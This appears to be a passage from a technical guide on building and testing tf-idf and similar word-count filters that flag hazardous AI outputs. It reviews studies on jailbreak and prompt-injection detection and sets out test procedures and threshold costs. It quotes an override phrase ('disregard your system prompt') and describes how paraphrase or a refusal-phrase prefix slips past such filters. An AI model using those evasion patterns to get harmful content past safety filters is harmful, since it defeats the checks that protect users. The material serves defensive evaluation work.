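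By analogy, bigrams should add little to a filter that only recognises answers about electrical repairs, and more to one that separates sound advice from dangerous advice. There is too little evidence from harmful text to confirm this. Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, sorted 839 quotations from politicians, campaigners, extremists and terrorists into three classes, and single words gave better overall accuracy than bigrams. But they tested bigrams only as a replacement for single words, and they removed stop words first, which destroys phrases such as "not safe". Only 28 quotations were in the terrorist class.

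Majhi and colleagues had far more data, with 5,924 test prompts, but they did not test single words alone, so we cannot tell from their results what bigrams add. On prompts similar to the training data, F1 was 0.964 for words and bigrams, 0.959 for characters and 0.964 for both. Any difference between words and bigrams alone and the combined version was well within chance. The versions that used characters did somewhat better than words and bigrams alone on prompts with deliberately altered spelling. In a separate hate-speech collection, adding characters to words and bigrams raised F1 from 0.824 to 0.838.

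A filter that counts phrases also cannot detect when a text is only quoting one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) examined a tf-idf filter for prompt injection whose strongest terms included "disregard", "instructions" and "system". Words about overriding instructions appeared in 22.7% of 872 harmless prompts on related subjects. The filter assigned a 0.85 probability of injection to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attack, a mistake that counting longer phrases might have prevented. It also assigned 0.72 to a question about why "disregard your system prompt" is a risky phrase, which would still match a filter that counted the whole phrase.

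None of the studies cited here compares single words with phrases for filtering model outputs. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) comes closest. It examines the weights of a tf-idf filter trained on models' answers to harmful and harmless requests. Phrases such as "start by", "here are" and "you should" were among the strongest signs of a harmful answer, and none of the top 50 terms named a harm. The filter had learned to recognise instructions, which tend to be hard to distinguish from other text by single words alone. It wrongly flagged a refusal that offered help with the words "here are some resources".

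Those weights may partly reflect how Luo and Gowda labelled the answers. They used automatic rules, one of which looked for harmful or instruction-like text, so the filter may have learned that rule. The phrases also had poor recall. Only three of the 16 harmful answers from one small model contained "start by", "the following", "you should" or "here are".

A builder with labelled answers can run the missing comparison by training the filter with and without bigrams, keeping the same single-word columns both times. All answers to the same prompt should go together into either the training data or the test data, as in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*. Otherwise the test will overstate how much bigrams help, because a model repeats whole phrases when it answers the same prompt twice.

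## Testing the filter on paraphrase and unfamiliar vocabulary

A builder usually tests a filter by setting aside a random fifth of the labelled texts as a test set, training on the rest and measuring recall or AUROC on the test set. Even if the builder keeps all answers to one prompt on the same side of the split, both sides share the same AI model, subjects and labellers. The hazardous texts in the test set therefore use much the same words as those in the training set. Such a test shows how well the filter recognises words it has already learned, but an operator also needs to know how well it handles paraphrase and unfamiliar vocabulary.

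### Why an ordinary test set is too easy

A filter's recall R depends on how many hazardous answers contain one of its strong terms:

R = π · R₁ + (1 − π) · R₀

Here π is the share of hazardous answers that contain at least one strong term, R₁ is the recall on those answers, and R₀ is the recall on the rest. Suppose R₁ is 95%, R₀ is 20%, and π is 80% in the test set. Recall is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%. If users then ask about subjects that the labelled set barely covered, and π falls to 50%, the same filter's recall falls to 57.5%.

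A closely related measure is the "fire rate", the share of texts in which a feature detects anything. Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, uses it to explain poor results in a contest to distinguish AI-written solutions from human ones. A feature that checked for the heading "Final Answer" had a fire rate of 93.6% in the training data and 0% in the test data, so it contributed nothing to the test result.

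The same contest had a safety task, in which programs judged whether an AI model's written reasoning was unsafe. Condrey's tf-idf classifier had an F1 of 0.793 on held-back training data and 0.500 on the official test. A neural classifier's F1 fell further, from 0.834 to 0.448. The two sets of texts differed in much more than word choice. The training texts were 8,000 to 12,000 characters long and in one language, while the test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. According to the *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the task also included harmless requests containing risky words.

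In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar sources on a larger scale, with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary requests. The classifier was a logistic regression on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. With a random split, its AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out, AUROC was 0.912.

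Part of the explanation is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so any clue to a text's source was also a clue to its label. A word filter can learn such clues just as easily. If many of the harmless examples are office e-mails, as some of Fomin's were, "meeting" and "attached" will get negative weights unrelated to hazard.

Outright copies also inflate test scores. Górski and colleagues, who built the Polish safety classifier described earlier, compared their training data with a public benchmark they had hoped to use. They found 899 of the benchmark's 900 texts in the training data and had to drop the benchmark.

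### Two kinds of paraphrase

Even when the subject stays the same, an answer can use different words. The effect of a paraphrase on a linear score depends only on the weighted terms that it removes or adds. If y is a paraphrase of x and the filter uses raw counts, then

s(y) − s(x) = Σₜ wₜ · [nₜ(y) − nₜ(x)]

The electrical-repair filter gives "power" a weight of 2, "panel" 1.5 and "open" 0.5, with b = −1 and a threshold of 2. Here are its scores for answer A and two paraphrases:

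| Text | Weighted terms | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| "turn off the power then open the panel" | power, panel, open | 3 | Yes |
| "switch off the power before you take the cover off the panel" | power, panel | 2.5 | Yes |
| "cut the electricity then take the cover off the fuse box" | none | −1 | No |

Answer A scores 1 point above the threshold, so the filter will still flag it if its score drops by up to 1 point. Removing "open" lowers the score by 0.5, while removing "panel" lowers it by 1.5.

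The filter handles a paraphrase well if the technical terms remain, because the verbs, connecting words and sentence structure that change usually carry little weight. Replacing the technical terms with everyday names, descriptions or abbreviations removes the words the filter relies on. The third text in the table gets the same score as a bread recipe, so a threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the recipe. More training data helps only if it contains the replacement words.

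A paraphrase is more likely to keep technical terms in some subjects than in others. A protein or a chemical may have only a few accepted names, and a writer who wants to be precise will normally use one of them. That may be why the biology blocklist from *Deep Ignorance* had high recall on rewritten documents. Encouragement to self-harm requires no technical vocabulary, so there may be no fixed terms for a paraphrase to keep. A builder should therefore report results separately for each category of hazard.

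A filter that relies on phrases loses more, since the second text in the table keeps only three of answer A's seven bigrams.

### Taking the strongest words out of the test set

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* used two test sets to measure how much its tf-idf logistic regression filter depended on familiar words. The paper tested the filter on users' messages to a chatbot for toxicity and jailbreaking, sentences from film reviews for sentiment, and an OpenAI dataset for moderation, but not on a model's answers.

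A keyword-holdout test uses only texts that contain none of the filter's strongest terms. Here, the researchers removed every test text, positive or negative, that contained any of the 50 single words most predictive of the category. For the matched-vocabulary test, they selected equal numbers of positive and negative texts with similar vocabularies, so that individual words were less predictive.

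They compared the filter with a linear classifier that used a language model's internal activations as input. They had trained this classifier on labelled texts using one model, then transferred it to a smaller model without further labels. The table shows AUROC.

| Category | Classifier | Standard test | Keyword-holdout | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Tf-idf | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
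| | Activations | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | Tf-idf | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| | Activations | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | Tf-idf | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| | Activations | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | Tf-idf | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| | Activations | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |

On the standard toxicity test, the tf-idf filter rated the harmless text as more toxic in about 10% of pairs of harmless and toxic texts. This rose to 25% on the keyword-holdout test and 29% with matched vocabulary. The filter still did better than chance without its 50 most predictive words, so less predictive words also helped it identify toxic text.

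The activation classifier's score rose slightly on the keyword-holdout test for toxicity, which suggests that the filter did poorly because it had lost its main evidence rather than because the remaining texts were unusually hard to judge. The classifier's score may have risen because the test also removed harmless texts containing alarming words, which may be difficult for any classifier.

The keyword-holdout comparison is somewhat unfair to the tf-idf filter because the researchers chose the words by that filter's weights and did not remove the texts that were easiest for the activation classifier to classify. In the fairer comparison with matched vocabulary, the tf-idf filter lost twice as much AUROC as the activation classifier on toxicity (0.20 against 0.10) and on moderation (0.14 against 0.07), but both lost about 0.15 on jailbreaking.

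For sentiment, removing the strongest words lowered the filter's score by 0.14, while matching the vocabulary lowered it by only 0.01. Favourable and unfavourable reviews may already have had similar vocabularies apart from a few strong words.

The jailbreaking test has no keyword-holdout result because every jailbreaking text in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words, so removing those texts left no positives to rank. A short word list can therefore cover an entire dataset, and the tf-idf filter outscored the activation classifier on this one. But how the filter would treat a jailbreak that used none of the words is unknown, because there were no such jailbreaks in the dataset to test. On the moderation test, the 95% confidence interval for the activation classifier ran from 0.72 to 1.0 after the removal, probably because few positives were left.

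Both tests select from existing texts without rewriting any. The toxic messages that lack the top 50 words may be milder than the others, or toxic in a different way. The drop from 0.904 to 0.751 therefore does not measure how the score would change if the same messages were worded differently.

### The effect of having few labels

The filter scored an AUROC of 0.904 on toxicity after training on about 5,000 labelled messages, of which roughly 380 were toxic. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* also trained it on smaller random samples, ten of each size, and averaged the toxicity AUROCs for each size.

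| Labelled messages | Standard test | Keyword-holdout | Matched vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.668 | 0.508 | 0.576 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.560 | 0.604 |
| 500 | 0.836 | 0.668 | 0.645 |
| All | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |

About 7.5% of the messages were toxic, so a sample of 25 contained around two toxic ones and a sample of 500 around 38. With 25 labels, the filter was no better than guessing once the strongest words were gone. With 500 labels, it did as well on the keyword-holdout test as it had on the standard test with 25.

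A filter needs many examples to learn the less obvious terms, which are all it has left when the obvious ones are missing. Much of this need for examples doesn't show up in the standard test. A builder with 500 labels would see an AUROC of 0.836, only 0.07 below the full result, and might decide that labelling more texts was not worth the cost.

The filter needed far fewer labels for jailbreaking, presumably because a few distinctive words identified nearly all the positives. It averaged 0.842 on the standard test with 25 labels and 0.967 with 500, though the 25-label results varied widely between samples, with a standard deviation of 0.13.

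### Rewriting the answers

Measuring the effect of paraphrase directly requires pairs of texts with the same meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, built sets of such texts from model answers and tested six guard models on them. A small language model wrote the answers, rephrased each one several times and checked that the meaning had stayed the same. The researchers also checked two more sets by hand, each with 15 to 18 human-written ways of refusing or agreeing.

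The main measure was the label flip rate, the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase gets the opposite label. The rate was between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard model, for answers the model had confidently rated unsafe, and below 1% for answers it had confidently rated safe. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, which counts as unsafe. The word "unsafe" alone may have caused this error, as it could in a word filter.

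Pinneri and Louizos show that replacing a word filter with a neural network does not by itself solve the problem of paraphrase. They did not test word-count filters, so their results do not establish which kind handles paraphrase better.

The flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases, because each one is another chance for the label to change. If each paraphrase independently has a 10% chance of changing the label, an answer with ten paraphrases has a 65% chance of at least one change (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The flip rate is also useful only alongside recall, because a filter that never flags anything has a flip rate of zero. Pinneri and Louizos saw a similar problem when they trained guard models to give each set of paraphrases its average score. The flip rate fell, but partly because the models now rated nearly everything as safer, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell too.

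The paraphrasing instructions only required the model to preserve the meaning and tone, so it could either keep or replace technical terms. A word filter could do well on such a set simply because the paraphrasing model tended to keep those terms.

### Unfamiliar prompts in Polish

Górski and colleagues tested word-count classifiers on data from a different source but did not control the vocabulary. The classifiers used tf-idf values for single words, bigrams and runs of three to five characters. The researchers compared them with their neural classifier on familiar data (from the same collections as the training texts) and on the 520 unfamiliar user prompts they had also used to test spelling normalisation. The table shows macro F1 over the five categories of harm.

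| Classifier | Familiar data | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, naive Bayes | 0.717 | 0.393 |
| Word counts, logistic regression | 0.868 | 0.462 |
| Neural classifier | 0.911 | 0.496 |

Górski and colleagues conclude that classifying familiar data is mostly a matter of vocabulary. They also write that the neural classifier is more robust to paraphrase and to changes in the kind of text, but these figures give little support for that. Both classifiers' scores fell by a little over 0.4 on the unfamiliar prompts, and the neural classifier's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.043 to 0.034.

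The unfamiliar prompts are a poor basis for fine comparisons because nearly all of them concern crime. They include almost no safe text, so flagging too much barely lowers a classifier's score. When Górski and colleagues readjusted the neural classifier's probabilities and thresholds using some of the unfamiliar prompts, its macro F1 on the others rose to 0.699, but with those settings it labelled every safe text in another test set as crime. They did not readjust the word-count classifiers this way, so the fair comparison is between the unadjusted scores, 0.462 and 0.496.

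The drop also has several possible causes. Most of the training texts were statements, such as hateful posts, while the unfamiliar prompts were instructions to an AI model. A word filter can fail on such prompts because the hazardous words are new, or because it learned its weights and thresholds from a different style of text. A keyword-holdout test on the familiar data would have helped separate these causes.

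### Prompts are a poor substitute for answers

A filter's scores on the prompts in these tests may not predict its scores on responses, because models often refuse hazardous requests, which makes the exchange harmless. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested classifiers on 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, 3.6% of them harmful. It measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about 0.036, the base rate. The best classifier scored 0.885 when it read both the prompt and the response, but only 0.052 when it read the prompt alone.

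The classifiers had trained on complete prompt-response pairs, so one trained on prompts alone might have done better than 0.052. Even so, most of the evidence was in the response. A test of an output filter needs responses, including refusals that repeat the request's hazardous words.

### Answers from another model

Luo and Gowda did test a tf-idf filter on model outputs. They sampled several answers to each request from four small models, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. They then trained the filter on one model's answers and tested it on another's. Some of the results, with three answers per request, were:

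| Trained on answers from | Tested on answers from | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 0.95 |
| DistilGPT-2 | Gemma | 0.82 |
| Gemma | Qwen 0.5B | 0.60 |
| Qwen 0.5B | Gemma | 0.52 |

The two Qwen models belong to the same family and differ mainly in size, so they probably phrase their answers in similar ways. Qwen 0.5B and Gemma come from different companies, and when the filter was transferred between them, its accuracy was close to chance in one direction and only a little better in the other. An operator who switches to a new AI model could therefore lose most of the filter's accuracy, even if users ask the same questions.

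Whether two models are related does not fully explain the results, because the filter scored 0.82 for DistilGPT-2 and Gemma, which are also unrelated. Luo and Gowda suggest that weakly aligned models, which have had little or no training to refuse harmful requests, use more explicit language, so a filter trained on their answers learns terms that also identify harmful answers from other models. The difference could also be due to chance, because Gemma produced only four harmful outputs in this setting. AUROC is an average over the harmful texts, so moving just one of the four from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower it by 0.25, and the gap between 0.82 and 0.52 is only slightly larger. The small number of harmful examples may also explain why a filter trained on Gemma's answers did badly on Qwen's.

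The filter was of little practical use even where it could rank answers to some extent. When tested on Gemma without any change of model, it had an AUROC of 0.670, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.051, where about 2% of cases were harmful. The scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlapped almost completely.

The learned weights help explain why the filter transferred so unevenly. Its strongest signs of harm were the tutorial phrases described in the previous section, such as "start by". Its strongest signs of harmlessness included expressions of refusal, such as "can not" and "unfortunately", and essay words, such as "therefore" and "conclusion". One highly weighted term, "url_0", seems to be left over from text processing. All of these reflect how a model writes, which can change from one model to the next. The filter missed some harmful answers written as stories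 or descriptions, which lacked the tutorial phrases.

Detectors that read activations can also perform worse when they are trained on another model's answers. *TRACE* (2026) tested two such detectors after replacing the labelled training answers from the model under test with answers from another model. One detector, Kelp, had an F1 of 0.916 on Llama's answers when it was trained on Llama's answers and 0.605 when it was trained on InternLM's. The F1 of the other, TRACE, did not fall by more than 0.055 in any combination of models.

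### Labels made by rules

Luo and Gowda used automatic rules, not human readers, to decide which answers were harmful. One rule checked whether the model had refused, and another looked for harmful or instruction-like content. This is quick and consistent, but a rule that looks for certain words gives an advantage to a filter that counts words.

A rule from another study shows how large the advantage can be. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) labelled about 215,000 responses with a rule that counted a response as a successful jailbreak if it contained none of 30 refusal phrases, did not begin with an error message and was at least ten characters long. A filter with one column for each of the 30 phrases, a weight of −1 for each, b = 0 and a threshold of 0 flags an answer only if none of the phrases occurs. If error messages and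 very short answers are excluded, this filter agrees with the rule every time and its AUROC on those labels is 1, even though it has no term for any hazard and would flag a harmless answer such as a cake recipe.

Such a rule can also make the test count a filter's mistakes as correct decisions. For example, "I can't recommend doing this yourself, but here is how to open the panel" contains a refusal phrase and then gives the instructions. A rule that treats "I can't" as a refusal labels this answer harmless, so a filter that lets it through is scored as correct. The study mentions this kind of error, as well as refusals that use none of the listed phrases, and it used a language model as a second judge.

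For similar reasons, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* used a language model with written criteria, rather than keyword rules, to label answers for a separate experiment. An answer that gave the requested content after a disclaimer counted as compliance, and a polite reply with no useful content counted as a refusal, whatever words it used. The researchers tried the model on 100 answers and checked its reasoning before using it on the rest.

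Luo and Gowda's filter reached an AUROC of 0.702 on DistilGPT-2 and 0.670 on Gemma, far below what it would have scored if it had simply reproduced its labelling rules. It may have had too few harmful examples to learn the rules, and random labelling errors would also have lowered its scores. The labels could therefore have made the filter look better or worse than it is, and only human labels on a sample of the same answers would show which.

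### A test procedure

The builder should first run an ordinary test on answers from the model that the filter will check, labeled by people who have read each answer in full. The result is the baseline for the harder tests. Before running this test, the builder should set the threshold and search the training data for copies of test answers.

For the keyword-holdout test, the builder ranks terms by their weights on the training data, removes every test answer that contains one of the top 50, and measures recall and AUROC on the rest. Repeating this with the top 10 and the top 200 shows whether the filter depends on a few words or a broad vocabulary. The report should give the number of hazardous answers left each time. If none remain, as with the jailbreaking messages, the builder needs to collect hazardous answers that use other words before drawing any conclusion about such answers. For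 a filter with bigrams, removing answers that contain a listed word also removes every phrase built on that word.

Next, experts in each category of hazard take hazardous answers and write two paraphrases of each, one that keeps the technical terms and one that replaces them. A second expert, who has not seen the filter's scores, confirms that all three versions would be equally useful to a reader. The builder then compares recall on the originals with recall on each kind of paraphrase. A large drop on the paraphrases that keep the terms suggests that the filter relies on phrasing, as Luo and Gowda's did. A drop only on the paraphrases that replace the terms suggests gaps in the vocabulary.

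Experts should also write harmless answers, such as safety warnings, that use the same technical terms, because a filter that flagged every text on the subject would otherwise score well on the test. The test texts must stay out of the training data. Since some are hazardous, only the people running the test should have access to them. A hundred originals are enough for a rough result. If the filter catches half of the hundred paraphrases of one kind, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 60%.

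The last test uses prompts that were not in the training set, answered by a different AI model, preferably one from another company. The builder should collect at least several dozen hazardous answers, since four are too few to tell a good filter from a bad one. Running the filter on the original model's answers to the same prompts shows how much of any drop in performance comes from the new prompts and how much from the change of model.

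If the training set already includes answers from several models, the builder can also find the terms that depend on one of them. Fomin's "retention" measure compares a feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight after retraining without one source. For a term t, it is

rₜ = minᵢ wₜ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wₜ

where wₜ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the weight after leaving out source i. Suppose "start by" has a weight of 3 in the full filter but only 0.3 without one model's answers. Its retention is at most 0.1, so nearly all of its weight came from that model. A negative value means that the term changed from a sign of hazard to a sign of harmlessness, or the reverse. Fomin applied the measure to features of language models' internal activity and found that 28% to 44% of the top ones depended on particular datasets. In a word filter, the builder can read the terms with low retention and decide whether each one names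 a hazard or is merely a habit of one model.

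## Setting the threshold and reducing false alarms

The tests in the previous section use collections with many hazardous texts. In a live service, such texts may be so rare that even a low false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

### When hazardous answers are rare

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 are hazardous. A filter with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 90 of the hazardous answers and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged answers are hazardous, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flagged answer would need about 336 hours to check them all.

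If B is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, precision is

P = BR / (BR + (1 − B)F)

Solving for F gives the false-positive rate that a target precision requires:

F = R · B/(1 − B) · (1 − P)/P

For a precision of 50%, the last factor is 1, so F = 0.9/9,999, or about 0.009%. The filter can therefore flag at most 90 of the 999,900 harmless answers. The table shows other values, all at 90% recall.

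| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

A small test set cannot confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.009%. At that rate, a filter would wrongly flag about three in 33,000 harmless answers, so a test on 1,000 harmless answers would probably produce no false alarms. A filter with a rate five times higher would probably produce none on that test either. Measuring the rate to within about 20% of its true value takes roughly 100 false alarms, which would require testing about 1.1 million harmless answers.

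### What misses and false alarms cost

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall, so the operator has to decide how many false alarms one more hit is worth. If a miss costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, flagging an answer is worthwhile when the probability that it is hazardous exceeds

C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Androutsopoulos and colleagues treated deleting a legitimate e-mail as 999 times as bad as letting spam through, which means deleting a message only if it has more than a 99.9% chance of being spam. For hazardous answers, a miss is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the filter should flag any answer with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hazardous.

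This rule needs reliable probabilities, which naive Bayes in particular does not provide. The operator can instead count the mistakes at several thresholds and add up the harm they do. The counts below are made up and cover the same million answers. The last three columns give the total harm as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 100 | Cost if a miss = 1,000 |
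|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 9,999 | 10,099 | 10,999 | 19,999 |
| 4 | 75 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,250 | 3,500 | 26,000 |
| 6 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 590 | 5,090 | 50,090 |
| No filter | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The best threshold is 6 if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, 4 if it is 100 times as bad and 2 if it is 1,000 times as bad. A badly chosen threshold can be worse than having no filter. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the errors made with the filter that catches 90% of hazardous answers are as bad as 10,999 false alarms, compared with 10,000 when the filter is off.

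Few operators can put a number on the harm from a missed answer, but they can use the table to decide how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more. Lowering the threshold from 4 to 2 catches 15 more hazardous answers and adds 8,999 false alarms, or about 600 for each extra catch. An operator who finds that too many has reason to keep the threshold at 4. The acceptable number depends on the category of hazard, since missing weapon instructions is worse than missing profanity. It also depends, as with junk mail, on what happens after a flag.

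ChatGPT's block on certain personal names in late 2024 may show what happens when the party that sets the threshold does not suffer from the false alarms. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the block to a hard-coded filter that stopped ChatGPT's output when one of the names appeared in any context. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) listed six affected names and noted that many belonged to people who had complained that ChatGPT had defamed them. One was the law professor Jonathan Turley, who, according to 404 Media, had written that ChatGPT made up a harassment claim against him.

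OpenAI could have been sued if its filter missed a name, while a false alarm cut off one chat and inconvenienced the user rather than the company. The filter applied only to the consumer apps, Willison said, so programs that used OpenAI's models directly could still produce the names.

### Figures from real traffic

Published false-positive rates on unselected traffic are scarce. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) report some for a neural classifier that sorts Polish text into five categories of harm. They ran it and several other guard models on 3,000 random, unfiltered user prompts, not on model outputs. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

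| Classifier | Flagged | Correct | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.1 | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| Bielik Guard 0.1B, version 1.0 | 110 | 74 | 36 | 67% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |

The paper reports a false-positive rate of 0.63% for version 1.1, or 19 of all 3,000 prompts, so the rate among harmless prompts alone is slightly higher. Version 1.1 produced only 85 flags, so the 95% confidence interval for its precision is wide, from about 68% to 85%. Human annotators judged each classifier's flags by that classifier's own definition of unsafe, so part of the gap between the models comes from differing definitions.

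The 78% precision depends on a fairly high base rate. At least 74 of the 3,000 prompts were harmful, or 2.5%, about 250 times the base rate in the example above. A filter with the same false-positive rate and 90% recall would have a precision of about 1.4% if only one answer in 10,000 were hazardous.

Nobody knows the classifiers' recall on this traffic, because the annotators read only the prompts that at least one classifier had flagged. This saves a lot of work but leaves out anything that every classifier missed. Reading a random sample of the rest is seldom practical. In the million-answer example, the filter leaves 10 hazardous answers among 989,911 unflagged ones, so a reader would have to read about 99,000 answers, on average, to find each one. Sampling more heavily just below the threshold helps if the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. For answers that score very low, the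 operator has to rely on test sets written for the purpose.

The two versions of Bielik Guard illustrate the trade-off in practice because they differ only in the threshold for crime. Changing it removed 17 false alarms and 8 correct flags on the 3,000 prompts, which is worthwhile if a miss is less than about twice as bad as a false alarm (17/8 = 2.1). Wróbel and colleagues preferred fewer false alarms because too many erode users' trust and may lead them to switch the safety features off. However, the same change lowered recall from 70.2% to 55.7% on the 520 harmful prompts that Górski and colleagues also used, nearly all of which are about crime, so it could well be the wrong choice for a service that mainly needs to catch serious crime.

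### Thresholds set on the wrong text

A threshold that works well on a test set can fail badly in use if the test set has a different mix of texts. Górski and colleagues adjusted a classifier on some of those same 520 prompts, choosing its thresholds to maximise F1. Since 505 of the 520 concerned crime, flagging everything as crime was almost always correct, and this method set the crime threshold at a probability of 0.025. As a result, the classifier labelled every safe text in another collection as crime.

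Retuning the thresholds on a collection in which 39% of the texts were safe reduced the false-positive rate on safe text to 5.5%. Górski and colleagues call this setting deployable, but it lowered macro F1 on the 520 harmful prompts from 0.700 to 0.496. It would also still produce about 55,000 false alarms per million safe answers.

They then tested the classifier on other collections without changing the new thresholds. The table shows how often it flagged texts that count as harmless in each collection.

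| Harmless texts | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Safe texts from the collection used to set the thresholds | 5.5% |
| Posts from a cyberbullying test | 10.9% |
| Machine-translated prompts to AI models | 35.7% |
| Near-misses from a hate-speech test | 57.8% |
| Social media posts that moderators had left up | 85.5% |

The last figure is so high partly because many of those posts were full of profanity, which the classifier had learned to flag. When text quoted or mentioned hate speech in order to condemn it, the classifier still labelled 39% to 52% of examples as hate, depending on the type. An operator could not use any of these rates to predict the false alarm rate for a chatbot that mostly answers questions about cooking and spreadsheets.

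Which of two classifiers raises fewer false alarms can change from one collection to another. HerBERT-PL-Guard wrongly flagged 7.0% of the harmless machine-translated prompts and Bielik Guard 19.7%, but on real traffic HerBERT-PL-Guard's rate was higher, at 4.7% against 0.63%. Górski and colleagues attribute this reversal to the base rate, since 43.7% of the translated prompts were harmful and only a few percent of the real ones. The base rate accounts for differences in precision, but it does not affect the false-positive rate. The harmless texts must also have differed between the two collections, and Bielik Guard was run with different thresholds.

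If only the base rate differs between the training data and the traffic, the threshold is easy to correct. Suppose a builder trains a logistic regression filter on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless answers. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of hazard in the training set, but a 0.01% chance in traffic where one answer in 10,000 is hazardous. A 50% chance in that traffic requires a score of ln(9,999) = 9.21. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops by ln(1,000) = 6.91, to 2.30. This calculation assumes that the harmless answers in the traffic resemble those in the training set, which the table above suggests is risky.

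It is safer to set the threshold using answers logged from the service itself. Nearly all of them are harmless, so the share that exceeds a given threshold gives an upper estimate of the false-positive rate without any labeling. In the million-answer example, the filter flags 1.009% of all answers, and its false-positive rate is 1%. At very high thresholds, hazardous answers make up more of the flags, so the estimate is less accurate, but there are few enough flags to read. At 50% precision, the filter in the example would flag 180 answers. The operator should check the threshold again when the AI model changes, or when a news event leads many users to ask about a subject that the filter covers.

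### Harmless answers that use hazardous words

Many false alarms come from answers that discuss a hazard without adding to it. A warning has to name the danger. News reports and histories name the weapons and methods people used, and medical advice about an overdose has to mention the drug, the amount and the symptoms. A refusal often repeats the request. These answers share their subjects with hazardous ones, and the filter relies on single words, which mostly indicate the subject.

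The operator of the electrical-repair filter may now want to flag only repair instructions. Each sentence below contains "power", "panel" and "open" once, so it scores 3, the same as answer A, and exceeds the threshold of 2.

| Kind of answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't explain how to open the power panel" |
| Warning | "never open the panel while the power is on" |
| News | "crews had to open a panel to restore power" |
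| History | "early homes had no panel to open when the power failed" |
| Medical advice | "after a shock from an open panel, cut the power and call an ambulance" |

Harmless answers that discuss a hazard can use up the whole allowance of false alarms. If there are 2,000 of them in a million answers, a filter limited to 90 false alarms can flag at most 4.5% of them, even if it raises no other false alarms.

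Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* how a keyword score went wrong on model outputs. They were studying how to keep a model safe after someone trains it further on harmful examples. One of their measures, a keyword harm score, gives an answer 10 points for each of 31 listed terms it contains, up to 100. The terms include "weapon", "illegal", "harm" and "address", and the program counts them even inside longer words.

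An appendix gives an example of how a polite refusal can score 30. It declines to "address" the request and calls the information "harmful" and "illegal", which matches three terms. A dangerous answer that used none of the 31 terms would score 0. Matching only whole words would lower the refusal's score to 20, since "harmful" would no longer count as "harm", but the refusal would still score higher than the dangerous answer.

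The same thing seems to have happened in the experiment. The researchers tested three versions of a model on ten harmful requests, before and after the harmful training.

| Version | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harm score before | Harm score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 24 | 20 |
| Vaccine-Only | 100% | 30% | 26 | 26 |
| Booster-Only | 100% | 50% | 27 | 19 |

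Refusals fell by half or more, but the harm score never rose. Akram and colleagues explain that words used in refusals had been raising the score, and these disappeared once the model began to comply. They relied on OpenAI's moderation classifier instead. The test used only ten requests, and a repeat of the first row gave a score of 32 before the training instead of 24, so the small falls in the score mean little, though the lack of any rise is more informative.

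Negative weights for refusal phrases would reduce false alarms, but they can also let real hazards through. If "can't" has a weight of −2 in the electrical-repair filter, the refusal in the table scores 1 and passes. So does "I can't recommend it, but open the panel and reset the power". Scoring each sentence separately reduces this problem, but only when the refusal and the instructions are in different sentences, which they aren't here.

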